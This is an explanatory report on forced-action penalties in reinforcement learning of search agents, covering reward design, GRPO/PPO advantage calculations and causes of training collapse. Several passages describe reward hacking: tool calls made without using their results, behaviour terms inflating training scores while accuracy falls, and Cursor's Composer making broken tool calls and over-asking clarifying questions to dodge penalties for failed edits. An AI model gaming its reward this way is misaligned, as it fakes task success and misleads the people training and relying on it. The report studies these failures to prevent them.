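# Forced-action penalties for language-model agents: training stability and reward hacking

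## What is a forced-action penalty?

A forced-action penalty is a reduction in the reward a language-model agent receives during reinforcement learning if it finishes a task without taking an action the designer requires. A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps, such as querying a search engine, before it gives a final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the better-scored behaviour more likely. This report discusses penalties for two required actions, searching and answering.

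Designers usually score search agents with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. This reward is easy to compute, since a program can compare the answer with a reference, and it leaves the agent free to find its own way of searching. But it gives no credit for searching or for a wrong answer, and some agents trained this way stop searching or stop answering. A designer might respond with forced-action penalties, subtracting 0.1 points when an attempt contains no search and another 0.1 when it contains no answer. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested exactly this pair of penalties on two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. Most of the direct evidence on the pair comes from that study.

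### The search loop

Xu and colleagues built on Search-R1, a training method that Jin, Zeng and colleagues described in *Search-R1* (2025). *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the typical pipeline for the field. The prompt instructs the model to write search queries between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. The model then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it closes a search tag, the surrounding software halts it, sends the query to a retriever that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the three best-matching passages into the text. The model then continues from the extended text. If a step contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the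 model closes an answer tag or reaches its limit on actions.

In a short example from Xu and colleagues, the agent has to find out when Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja. It sends almost the same words as the question to the search engine, which returns the opening of the Wikipedia article on Abuja, including the date 12 December 1991. The agent copies the date between the answer tags and stops. Researchers call a complete attempt like this, from the question to the end of the agent's output, a rollout. This rollout contains a search and an answer, so neither penalty would apply.

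A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that the search engine supplied. The model should be trained only on the text it wrote, so Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the training loss. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% correct answers across seven question-answering benchmarks with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

### Scoring an answer

Most of this work uses two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. EM is 1 if the agent's answer matches the reference word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. If the agent in the Nigerian example had answered "1991", its answer would share one word with a three-word reference, and its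 F1 would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.

| Agent's answer (reference: 12 December 1991) | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | 1 | 1 |
| December 1991 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 February 1976 | 0 | 0 |
| no answer | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, which are the ones that matter for forced-action penalties, a wrong date and no answer earn the same reward under either score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) states this convention explicitly in its definitions. It remains unsettled which score trains the better agent. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters and got their worst results from EM on every random seed, whereas Xu and colleagues found plain F1 worse than EM at 3 and 7 billion parameters.

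### From scores to training

The algorithms used here are policy-gradient methods. The "policy" is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a batch of rollouts is scored, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, from each rollout's score. The result is called the advantage. The baseline is needed because a score of 0.7 may be good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

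PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as its baseline. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the critic is usually about as large as the model, which roughly doubles the memory a run needs, and that when the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift too.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. It lets the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

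advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In Verma's example, four attempts at one question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Since all four attempts are at the same question, its difficulty cancels out. But if all four score the same, whether all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

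REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the oldest and simplest of the three. In its basic form, it weights each rollout by its reward, and a baseline is optional. Xu and colleagues attribute its good results in their experiments to the absence of an external baseline. But their appendix reports that they sampled five responses per question to estimate a baseline for REINFORCE as well as for GRPO, so their comparison is not a clean test of training with and without one.

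With any algorithm, an outcome reward arrives only once, at the end of the run, and is the training signal for every earlier step. A pointless search that precedes a correct answer can therefore become more likely along with the answer.

Training of this kind can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. Training collapse is a sudden, lasting fall in reward. Jin and colleagues observed it with GRPO after many training steps, while PPO stayed stable, although the two algorithms reached similar final performance. Reward hacking means obtaining reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, and it looks like success in the training metrics. Verma reports a search agent whose reward combined an F1 score with four terms for behaviour, such as grounding answers in the retrieved text and avoiding repeated queries. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but exact match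 on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the behaviour terms rewarded the agent whether or not its answer was right. The same run then collapsed around step 1,302, so both failures can occur in one run.

A forced-action penalty is a term added to the reward to remedy collapse. An agent may learn to satisfy any added term superficially. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in theory but report that the effect in their runs was positive. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes tool-call hacking, the variant most relevant to search agents, in which the agent collects the reward by making properly formatted tool calls, but its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return.

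### The family of forced-action terms

Besides penalising an omission, designers push an agent to act by rewarding a minimum number of calls, rewarding each call, or voiding the rollout if it doesn't act.

A penalty for omission lowers the reward when an agent never takes a particular action. Xu and colleagues' F1+ reward subtracts 0.1 from the F1 score if a rollout contains no search and another 0.1 if it contains no answer. *RetroAgent* (2026), which concerns an agent that plans chemical syntheses, uses a harsher scale. An attempt that searches but finds no complete route receives −1.0, and one that never makes a valid tool call receives −1.5. The extra 0.5 penalty targets malformed output more than reluctance, since it also applies to an agent that tries to call a tool but gets the format wrong every time.

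A minimum-call term rewards the model for passing the same check. Song and colleagues used one temporarily. In the first stage of training, on 350 questions, their model earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct format, with no reward for correct answers. They then removed the search reward and trained on F1. *S1-VL* (2026) reports adding a similar term to correct a mistake in the reward for a model that reasons about scientific images. An early version gave full marks for tool use to rollouts with no tool calls, and the model stopped calling tools. The revised reward gave those rollouts zero marks for tool use and added a bonus for making at least one call.

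A bonus for searching once and an equal penalty for not searching are arithmetically nearly equivalent. Both create the same difference in reward between rollouts that search and rollouts that do not, and the baseline removes whatever is common to all rollouts. The choice matters when another part of the reward depends on the reward's absolute level, such as a floor below which the total cannot fall.

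Rewarding each call is riskier, because it encourages the agent to make more calls than it needs. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme example from chemistry, in which the reward credited the agent for covering the tool calls in a reference solution but did not penalize extra calls. The trained agent made 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of episodes it used up its call budget without answering.

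Designers who do reward each call therefore attach conditions. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus of 0.005 per call, for up to 30 calls, and multiplies the total by the reward for the final answer. Under this rule, called outcome gating, an agent whose answer earns no reward gets no bonus, however much it searched. Even a perfect answer earns a bonus of at most 0.135. *ReZero* (2025) sets a weaker condition. It rewards each search after the first as long as the rollout ends with a properly tagged answer, even an incorrect one.

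Finally, a hard rule voids the rollout. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a response that departs from the required tag format receives no reward. In *Harness-1* (2026), where the agent selects documents, an attempt that ends with nothing selected receives −0.2 instead of its usual reward. Song and colleagues' second training stage has the same effect, though it uses a deduction. It subtracts 2 points for incorrect format, and since F1 cannot exceed 1, no answer can make up the loss.

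How strongly each of these terms influences the agent depends on the reward for an ordinary failure. For the designs that lower the reward, the table lists the penalty next to the reward for an ordinary failure.

| Design | Required action | Failed attempt earns | Omission earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1+ (Xu and colleagues) | an answer, given that the agent has searched | 0 | −0.1 |
| *RetroAgent* | at least one valid tool call | −1.0 | −1.5 |
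| *Harness-1* | at least one selected document | 0.001 or more | −0.2 |
| Second stage of Song and colleagues | correct format, including a tagged answer | 0 | −2 |
| *Search Self-play* | correct format, including a tagged answer | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a voided response and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the rule lowers the agent's reward only when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly. It gives the agent no reason to try a question it cannot solve. The other four designs differ by making omission strictly worse than failure.

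### Three meanings of "refusal"

The word "refusal" causes confusion in this area because it can mean three different things. An agent may produce no answer, leaving nothing between the answer tags because the rollout stopped or ran out of steps or tokens. It may say honestly that it does not know, which researchers usually call abstention. Or it may decline a request, such as one for help building a weapon, because fulfilling it would cause harm.

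Xu and colleagues use "refusal" in the first sense. They use "answer refusal" and "answer avoidance" interchangeably for a learned habit of ending rollouts without an answer, and they measure it by the share of rollouts that contain an answer. Their experiments use collections of factual questions and involve no harmful requests.

Failing to answer is harder to distinguish from abstaining. Refusals such as "I cannot answer...", which sound like admissions of ignorance, are reported from the late stage of a run that collapsed under a prompt demanding explicit reasoning. But in the sample printed from that stage, the agent is asked when the first Curious George book came out, retrieves a passage that gives the year 1941, and repeats "1941" inside its reasoning tags without ever placing it between answer tags. (The reference answer is 1939, so 1941 would have scored zero anyway.) A no-answer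 penalty also doesn't depend on whether the agent admits ignorance. Under F1+, "I don't know" counts as an answer when it appears between answer tags, so it incurs the deduction only outside them.

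## Why do agents trained on outcomes stop answering or searching?

Xu and colleagues observed answer avoidance when training with plain F1, which was less stable than training with exact match. They used PPO and a prompt that asked for searches and answers but no written reasoning. To find the cause of the instability, they tracked overall accuracy, the share of rollouts that contained an answer (the answer rate), and accuracy among those answered rollouts. At both model sizes, when overall accuracy dropped sharply, the answer rate dropped too, while accuracy among answered rollouts stayed roughly level.

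Overall accuracy is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered questions. Suppose an agent is right on 45% of the questions it answers. If it goes from answering every question to answering only 40% of them, its overall accuracy falls from 45% to 18%, even though its answers are as accurate as before.

Xu and colleagues argue that agents stop answering because a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero reward. In their account, the agent defaults to giving no answer because that is simpler and avoids complex reasoning. They also describe this behaviour as a way of minimizing risk. They base their case for a no-answer penalty on this explanation, since the penalty makes a missing answer score lower than a wrong one.

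### Does the tie explain the silence?

Trying to answer has a higher expected reward than silence, even though silence and a wrong answer both earn 0. Suppose an agent answers a question in half of its attempts, and 40% of those answers are correct. Its average reward under exact match is 0.2. Attempts with an answer earn 0.4 on average, which is 0.2 above that baseline, while silent attempts earn 0, which is 0.2 below it. Training should therefore make answering more likely, and the same holds for any question the agent sometimes gets right. Silence doesn't avoid any penalty either, because the F1 reward doesn't penalize tokens, searches or wrong answers.

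The training curves are also evidence against the explanation. An agent that withheld only its wrong answers would lose no reward, its overall accuracy would hold steady, and its accuracy on answered questions would rise. In the runs of Xu and colleagues, overall accuracy fell and accuracy on answered questions stayed level. So the agents were withholding many answers that would have been right, which lowered their reward.

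With the same prompt and algorithm, training was more stable with exact match than with F1, which is a further difficulty for the idea that ties cause avoidance. Exact match produces more ties because it gives a partly right answer zero, the same as no answer, so it should have caused more avoidance if ties were the cause.

*EchoSpec* (2026) reports on a related behaviour, abstention, for questions whose supporting evidence was missing from the search corpus. When a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, any guess with some chance of matching the reference has a higher expected score than abstaining. Under this scoring, training Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1 cut abstention from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps, across three random seeds.

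On a question that the agent never gets right, every attempt earns zero whether or not it contains an answer, so training pushes in neither direction. This tie can explain why training on such questions doesn't stop a drift toward not answering once something else has started it. Because the same parameters produce the agent's behaviour on every question, a habit that forms on hard questions can spread to easy ones.

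The push must come from something else. One possible source appears in the run behind the Curious George example, which collapsed into repeated reasoning tags. Xu and colleagues trained it with an exact-match reward and the prompt that demanded explicit reasoning. Just before the collapse, the number of reasoning tags in a rollout correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in stable training. They suggest that the algorithm credited the tags for rewards that came from the answers, so the agent produced more and more tags. If so, the answer disappears because filler crowds it out. A correlation from one collapsing run can't establish this, but the comparison of prompts does show that training with the same reward can either stay stable or collapse.

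The F1 runs had no such instruction to reason, so we can't assume the tag loop occurred in them too. Xu and colleagues print four rollouts, three from the reasoning prompt and one from stable training without it, and none shows what a silent F1 rollout contained. Two other research groups have traced collapses in tool-using agents to causes largely unrelated to how the reward ranks silence.

### Lazy Likelihood Displacement

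Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, attribute GRPO's frequent collapse in search agents to Lazy Likelihood Displacement. This occurs when the probability that the model assigns to correct rollouts stagnates or falls during training, even though the algorithm is supposed to raise it.

The problem starts when nearly identical rollouts earn different rewards. In one example, the question is who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. Two rollouts send almost the same query and retrieve the same passages. One answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and is correct, while the other answers "North Queensland" and scores zero. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the first rollout makes the search query more likely and the second makes it less likely.

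These two pushes need not cancel out. A wrong rollout produces a larger gradient (the signal that changes the model's parameters) if the model assigned it a low probability than if it assigned it a high one. When such a rollout also resembles a correct one in the model's internal representations, the downward push can outweigh the upward push, making the correct rollout less likely. The model then assigns lower probability to everything it writes, so its next batch contains more improbable rollouts and the downward push grows stronger. Deng and colleagues call this feedback loop a death spiral.

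The run went through three phases. At first, the probability of correct rollouts stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly, but the reward kept rising, so a designer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. After step 120, the probability dropped steeply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

Deng and colleagues measured how a single GRPO update changes the probability of correct rollouts. They sampled eight rollouts per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and kept the questions that had both right and wrong rollouts. They applied one update for each question, measured the change, and restored the model before the next question. During the steep phase, correct rollouts became less likely on more than half of the questions. The test used only the first 50 training questions, but other measurements support the account.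 By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct one, so the overlap that the theory requires was common.

Their fix adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the model when a search or an answer loses probability in a rollout that did at least as well as its group's average. The term applies only if the step as a whole has become less likely, and only to the tokens whose probability fell. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and 0.2 prevented it. Across four versions of Qwen2.5, plain GRPO always collapsed within 300 steps, while the runs with the added term kept improving. The reward still depended only on the final answer, so an outcome reward is compatible with stable training, at least for GRPO.

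The same added term also taught Llama-3.2-3B to search, though only once per question. Under plain GRPO, the model had reasoned and answered without calling the search engine. With the added term, its average exact match rose from 0.212 to 0.374.

Lazy Likelihood Displacement is a good candidate explanation for the GRPO collapses that Xu and colleagues saw when they compared algorithms. It fits their F1 runs less well. Those runs used PPO with one rollout per question, so there was no group of right and wrong attempts whose updates could conflict, and Deng and colleagues describe PPO as comparatively stable. The symptoms also differ, since the GRPO model's output became increasingly random and then nonsensical, while the F1 agents stayed accurate on the questions they answered.

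### Corrupted control tokens

A model that calls tools has to mark where each call begins and ends and where its turn stops, using control tokens that the surrounding software reads as instructions. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that training can corrupt the model's use of these tokens while leaving its underlying ability largely intact.

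Hao and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls several tools over a conversation. The reward was 1 if the outcome and the calls both passed their checks, and 0 otherwise. They then sorted the outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by structure. Early in training, the model wrote either well-formed tool calls or ordinary replies. Later, stray pieces of tool-call markup appeared in the replies. By the end, most outputs were just the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn, so the model neither called a tool nor answered.

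Changing the call format shows that this was not avoidance, although it looks like it. Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools, once with the call format used in training and once with a different one.

| Test of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Before training (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V3, training format | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| ACEBench, training format | 31.6 | 0.0 |
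| ACEBench, different format | 26.0 | 24.75 |

After training, the model could do nothing in the format it was trained on, but in a different format it performed almost as well as before. If it had learned a general habit of avoiding work, it should have failed in both. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, however, the model scored zero in the different format both before and after training.

It is less clear why the control tokens gain so much probability. Hao and colleagues blame a lack of constraints on structure, but that describes the conditions for the collapse more than its cause. Empty calls earned zero, so the reward can't have favoured them. The control tokens may be reinforced whenever a rollout succeeds, because every successful tool call contains them, while the words between them vary from task to task.

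The remedy was to interrupt reinforcement learning at intervals with supervised training, in which the model imitates correct examples. Qwen2.5 scored 20.0% on BFCL-V3 when the examples were solutions to tasks it had just failed, and 25.75% when written analyses of its mistakes were added. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 12.5% to 23.25% with the solutions alone and to 19.5% with the analyses added. But the imitation tied Qwen2.5 to the format of the examples. On ACEBench, which uses a different format, the two versions trained this way scored 8.75% and 12.0%, down from 26.0% before any training.

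Xu and colleagues' agents were larger and used different tags, so these results do not carry over directly. Still, their agents failed much like the run with the reasoning prompt, with markup multiplying until it left no room for the action. A designer can easily check for this by reading a sample of silent rollouts. If they contain broken or repeated markup, the agent may be trying to act but failing to produce the required format.

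### Why agents stop searching

An agent that stops searching may still answer every question, relying on what the model memorized before this training began. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists skipped searches, repeated queries and malformed searches among the deficient behaviours that appear when designers reward only the final answer. Rollouts with such behaviours retrieved the needed evidence less often and scored lower on exact match. The comparison does not show how much of the gap the skipped searches caused, because the questions on which an agent skips searching may differ from the rest.

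Unlike silence, giving up on search can be a sensible response to the reward. If the retrieved passages make answers worse, rollouts without a search score higher, and training makes them more common. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained agents with search engines of different quality. Agents whose engine returned random noise learned to avoid retrieval altogether. Agents with a weak but working engine, which ranked passages by matching keywords, learned to search more often. Poor results therefore do not make an agent give up as long as another search can improve the answer.

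Later runs, from May 2026, tested useless searches separately from harmful ones. When the retriever returned three random passages for each query, Qwen2.5-3B started at about 1.1 searches per question and stopped searching within about 150 steps in all three runs. When the retriever returned nothing, the model did not learn to stop. One PPO run on single-hop questions, which need only one piece of evidence, rose from about 1.1 to 3.2 searches per question. Other runs stayed near one search or collapsed.

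The difference comes from how each kind of search result affects the reward. Random passages mislead the model and lower its score, whereas an empty result leaves it to answer from memory as before. The outcome reward includes no penalty for a wasted call, so training does not discourage searches that return nothing. In these runs, agents stopped searching when it lowered their reward and kept searching, or searched more, when it did not, which is evidence against the idea that agents drop actions to save effort.

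Milder retrieval faults may have a similar effect. When Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages returned per search in the original Search-R1 experiments, five passages made the reward rise fastest during the first 200 steps, but it then declined and became unstable. Three passages gave the highest reward after 500 steps. They hypothesize that the extra passages were often irrelevant and discouraged the model from using what it retrieved. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) points to gaps in the search corpus. When the documents that support an answer are missing, the agent may still earn its reward by guessing from memory. Training then reinforces guessing, even if searching would be better on questions that the corpus does cover.

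A good search can also go unrewarded. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which some agents search and another writes the answer. A useful search report may earn nothing because the answering agent fails to use it. The same can happen when a single agent finds the right passage but misreads it, because the zero reward for the wrong answer also counts against the search.

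Agents also stop using tools when they can solve problems by reasoning alone. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a tool that runs code to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model already trained to reason at length. On reasoning-heavy problems, the model scored well from the start but hardly ever called the tool, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training. Such long-reasoning models did use tools such as search engines on tasks that required knowledge they lacked.

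The reward in these runs already included 0.1 for every tool call, on top of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, but this bonus did not prevent the decline. This is probably because a bonus can only reinforce calls that occur. If no attempt at a problem contains a call, the algorithm cannot compare attempts that received the bonus with attempts that didn't. Yu and colleagues restored tool use by first training the model on examples of it, a warm start that made calls common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

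### When avoidance pays

In question answering scored by F1 or exact match, giving no answer never scores higher than giving a wrong one. Under rewards without this property, an agent can exploit the reward by avoiding action. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found two cases of this while training its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns real users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

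The first case arose from how Cursor filtered training data for Composer, which calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring.

A model can learn to make broken tool calls even when those calls are left out of its training data, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one. When training makes failed attempts at hard tasks less likely, the probability they lose goes to other outputs. Broken calls can gain some of it because training doesn't penalize them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

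In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilized. They do not give the new formula.

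Both cases had the incentive that F1 lacks. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed edit −1, and a question 0. An agent with a 30% chance of success expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from trying, so it does better to ask. (These values are illustrative, not Cursor's.) For the same reason, a question-answering agent can drift towards abstaining on everything if its designer deducts points for errors.

### What a forced-action penalty should cure

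A no-answer penalty should work best when silence spreads because the reward does nothing to discourage it. On a question the agent never gets right, a wrong answer still earns 0 while silence now earns −0.1, so training favours answering. The penalty should also help when reasoning tags crowd out the answer, because it lowers the reward of rollouts that run out of room before answering. In either case, the penalty works only if some attempts still contain an answer, because when every attempt is silent, all of them lose the same 0.1 and the baseline cancels it.

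The penalty should do little against Lazy Likelihood Displacement. The damage begins while the agent is still searching and answering, so there is no omission to penalize, and by the time omissions appear the model's probabilities have already deteriorated. The penalty could help more with corrupted control tokens, because it would rank an empty tool call below a well-formed attempt that fails, which Hao and colleagues' binary reward did not do. This could slow the corruption if the penalty applied from the start and the checking program did not mistake an opening marker for a real call.

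Whether a penalty would get an agent to search again depends on why it stopped. If random passages lower the expected F1 by 0.15, an agent still scores higher by not searching, even with a no-search penalty of 0.1. A larger penalty would make it search but would worsen its answers, so the remedy is a better retriever. With a long-reasoning model, the failure of the 0.1 bonus suggests that a no-search penalty of similar size would also fail, unless the model already searched in some of its attempts.

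Cursor's cases match the remedy most closely, since the fix for broken calls was also a penalty for failing to act properly. The size of the penalty matters here too. With the illustrative rewards above, a deduction of 0.1 would still leave asking a question far better than attempting an edit that will probably fail. An agent with a 30% chance of success would attempt the edit only if the deduction were more than 0.4. A deduction that large would also penalize the clarifying questions that Cursor wants Composer to ask.

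## How does the penalty change what training rewards?

Xu and colleagues define the F1+ reward as

R = F1 − α · [no search] − β · [no answer]

where a bracket equals 1 if the rollout lacks that action and 0 otherwise. They set both α and β to 0.1. If s is the F1 score of the answer, a rollout can end in four ways:

| | Gave an answer | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | s | −0.1 |
| Did not search | s − 0.1 | −0.2 |

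Xu and colleagues count the actions "in the step", where "step" must mean the whole rollout. Each turn of the search loop contains either a search or an answer, so counting per turn would subtract 0.1 for every turn, even in a good rollout.

A perfect answer from memory still earns 0.9, far more than a wrong answer after a search. When two rollouts have clearly different F1 scores, the deductions rarely change which one earns more. They matter most when the F1 scores are tied, as they are for a wrong answer and no answer. The effect of a 0.1 gap on the model then depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages.

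### A group of eight under GRPO

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a hard question. All eight search, but five give a wrong answer and three give none. With F1 as the reward, all eight earn 0, so every advantage is 0. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups like this and samples others instead.

Under F1+ the wrong answers still earn 0, but the silent rollouts earn −0.1. The group mean is −0.3 / 8 = −0.0375 and the standard deviation is about 0.0484, which gives these advantages:

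- wrong answer: (0 + 0.0375) / 0.0484 ≈ +0.77
- no answer: (−0.1 + 0.0375) / 0.0484 ≈ −1.29

Training now makes answering more likely on a question that the agent never got right.

Cutting β to 0.01 leaves both numbers unchanged. The distance of each reward from the mean shrinks tenfold, but so does the standard deviation, and the division cancels the change. In a group like this one, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts answered. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation would fail for a penalty about as small as that constant.)

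These advantages are as large as those for correct answers. If five rollouts in a group are right and three are wrong, plain F1 gives the same +0.77 and −1.29. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers on a question it cannot answer correctly as hard as it pushes towards right answers on an easier one. The update reinforces those specific wrong answers as well as answering in general. *CoRPO* (2025) traces this to the group baseline, which does not account for absolute correctness.

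The size of β matters again once the group contains a correct answer. The table shows the advantages for both kinds of group.

| Group of eight | β | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 3 silent | 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 5 wrong, 3 silent | 0.01 | none in group | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 5 wrong, 3 silent | 0.1 | none in group | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 silent | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
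| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 silent | 0.01 | +2.65 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 silent | 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 silent | 1 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |

The correct answer raises the standard deviation to about a third of a point, which is large compared with a penalty of 0.1. That penalty now puts the advantage of silence only 0.29 below that of a wrong answer, and a penalty of 0.01 puts it 0.03 below. In the last row, the penalty is large enough to make the group mean negative, so wrong answers get a positive advantage even though the group contains a correct one. In this group, that happens whenever β exceeds one third.

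*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases. When GRPO normalises a sum of several terms, each term's effective weight is its nominal weight times its standard deviation within the group, divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the no-answer penalty, this effective weight is exactly 1 in the first group at any β. In the second group, it is about 0.14 at β = 0.1 and 0.015 at β = 0.01. The paper's remedy is to standardise each term separately before combining them. In the first group, this would shrink the advantages to +0.077 and −0.129 at β = 0.1, and to a tenth of that at β = 0.01, so the designer could again control their size through β.

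The distortion is worst when answers are rare. If seven rollouts are silent and one answers, F1+ gives the answer an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65, whether it is right or wrong. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved the general version for a different reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The only answer in a group of size G gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, so every value of λ has the same effect as λ = 1. Under F1+ the advantage is always positive, because any answer scores higher than silence.

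*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that received a small extra reward at every step. The extra reward could change an episode's total only slightly, yet it produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. This happened because GRPO standardised over individual steps, with up to 200 in a group of about four trajectories. Among 200 steps, a single outlier can reach an advantage of √199 ≈ 14. A term can therefore have a large influence on training even when the amount it can add to the reward is capped.

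### PPO and REINFORCE

Xu and colleagues trained F1+ with PPO and with REINFORCE but not with GRPO, so their experiments do not test the cancellation calculated above. Under PPO, the size of the penalty normally still affects the size of the advantages. Suppose the critic predicts an average reward of −0.0375 for the hard question. A wrong answer then gets an advantage of about +0.04, silence gets about −0.06, and a correct answer would get +1.04. With β = 0.01, the first two shrink roughly tenfold. Many PPO implementations also standardise advantages over the whole batch, but a batch mixes many questions and normally contains correct answers, so the penalty stays small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

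Under REINFORCE without a baseline, a wrong answer after a search earns 0 and causes no update. Silence earns −0.1 and becomes less likely, which leaves more probability for other outputs, including answers. With a baseline, REINFORCE also makes wrong answers slightly more likely, as PPO does. In theory, the two versions give the same expected update, because subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's action only reduces noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this by replacing GRPO's group mean with a constant 0 (equivalent to REINFORCE) or 1. Both constants gave accuracy on science questions comparable to standard GRPO's.

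With either algorithm, the penalty weakens as silence spreads. Che and colleagues treat the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability p, and show that the expected update to the gate carries a factor p(1 − p). Under F1+, the push towards answering is then

p(1 − p) × (average score of an answer + β)

With β = 0.1 and a question the agent always gets wrong, this equals 0.025 when the agent answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers 1% of the time. The same penalty is 25 times weaker at the lower rate, so it is better at preventing answer avoidance than at reversing it. GRPO's push also fades as p falls. But in groups of eight where answers are very rare, it is about 26 times as strong as the plain update, because a lone answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while its raw reward is 0.1 higher than that of silence.

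### When searching pays

The no-search penalty changes a comparison that the agent makes implicitly on each question. If its expected F1 is s₁ with a search and s₀ without one, F1 favours searching when s₁ is greater than s₀. F1+ favours it when

s₁ > s₀ − α

The agent will therefore learn to search even when searching lowers its expected score, as long as the loss is smaller than α. For example, it might score an F1 of 0.60 from memory but 0.55 after a search, perhaps because the retrieved passages sometimes mislead it. The penalty lowers the reward for answering from memory to 0.50, so searching earns more reward even though the agent loses 0.05 F1 on every such question.

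The no-answer penalty can shift this balance back toward answering from memory. If searching makes the agent run out of room in one attempt out of ten, the expected reward from searching is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.485, which is lower than the expected reward from answering from memory. Under F1+, the reward for answering is at least β higher than for not answering, however unsure the agent is, so there is no similar threshold for whether to answer.

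F1 already rewards searching when it raises the score, so the penalty changes the best choice only when searching makes no difference or does harm. For example, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group may answer an easy question correctly, six after searching and two from memory. Under F1, all eight get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Under F1+, the two that didn't search get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, which trains the agent to search even when it can answer from memory.

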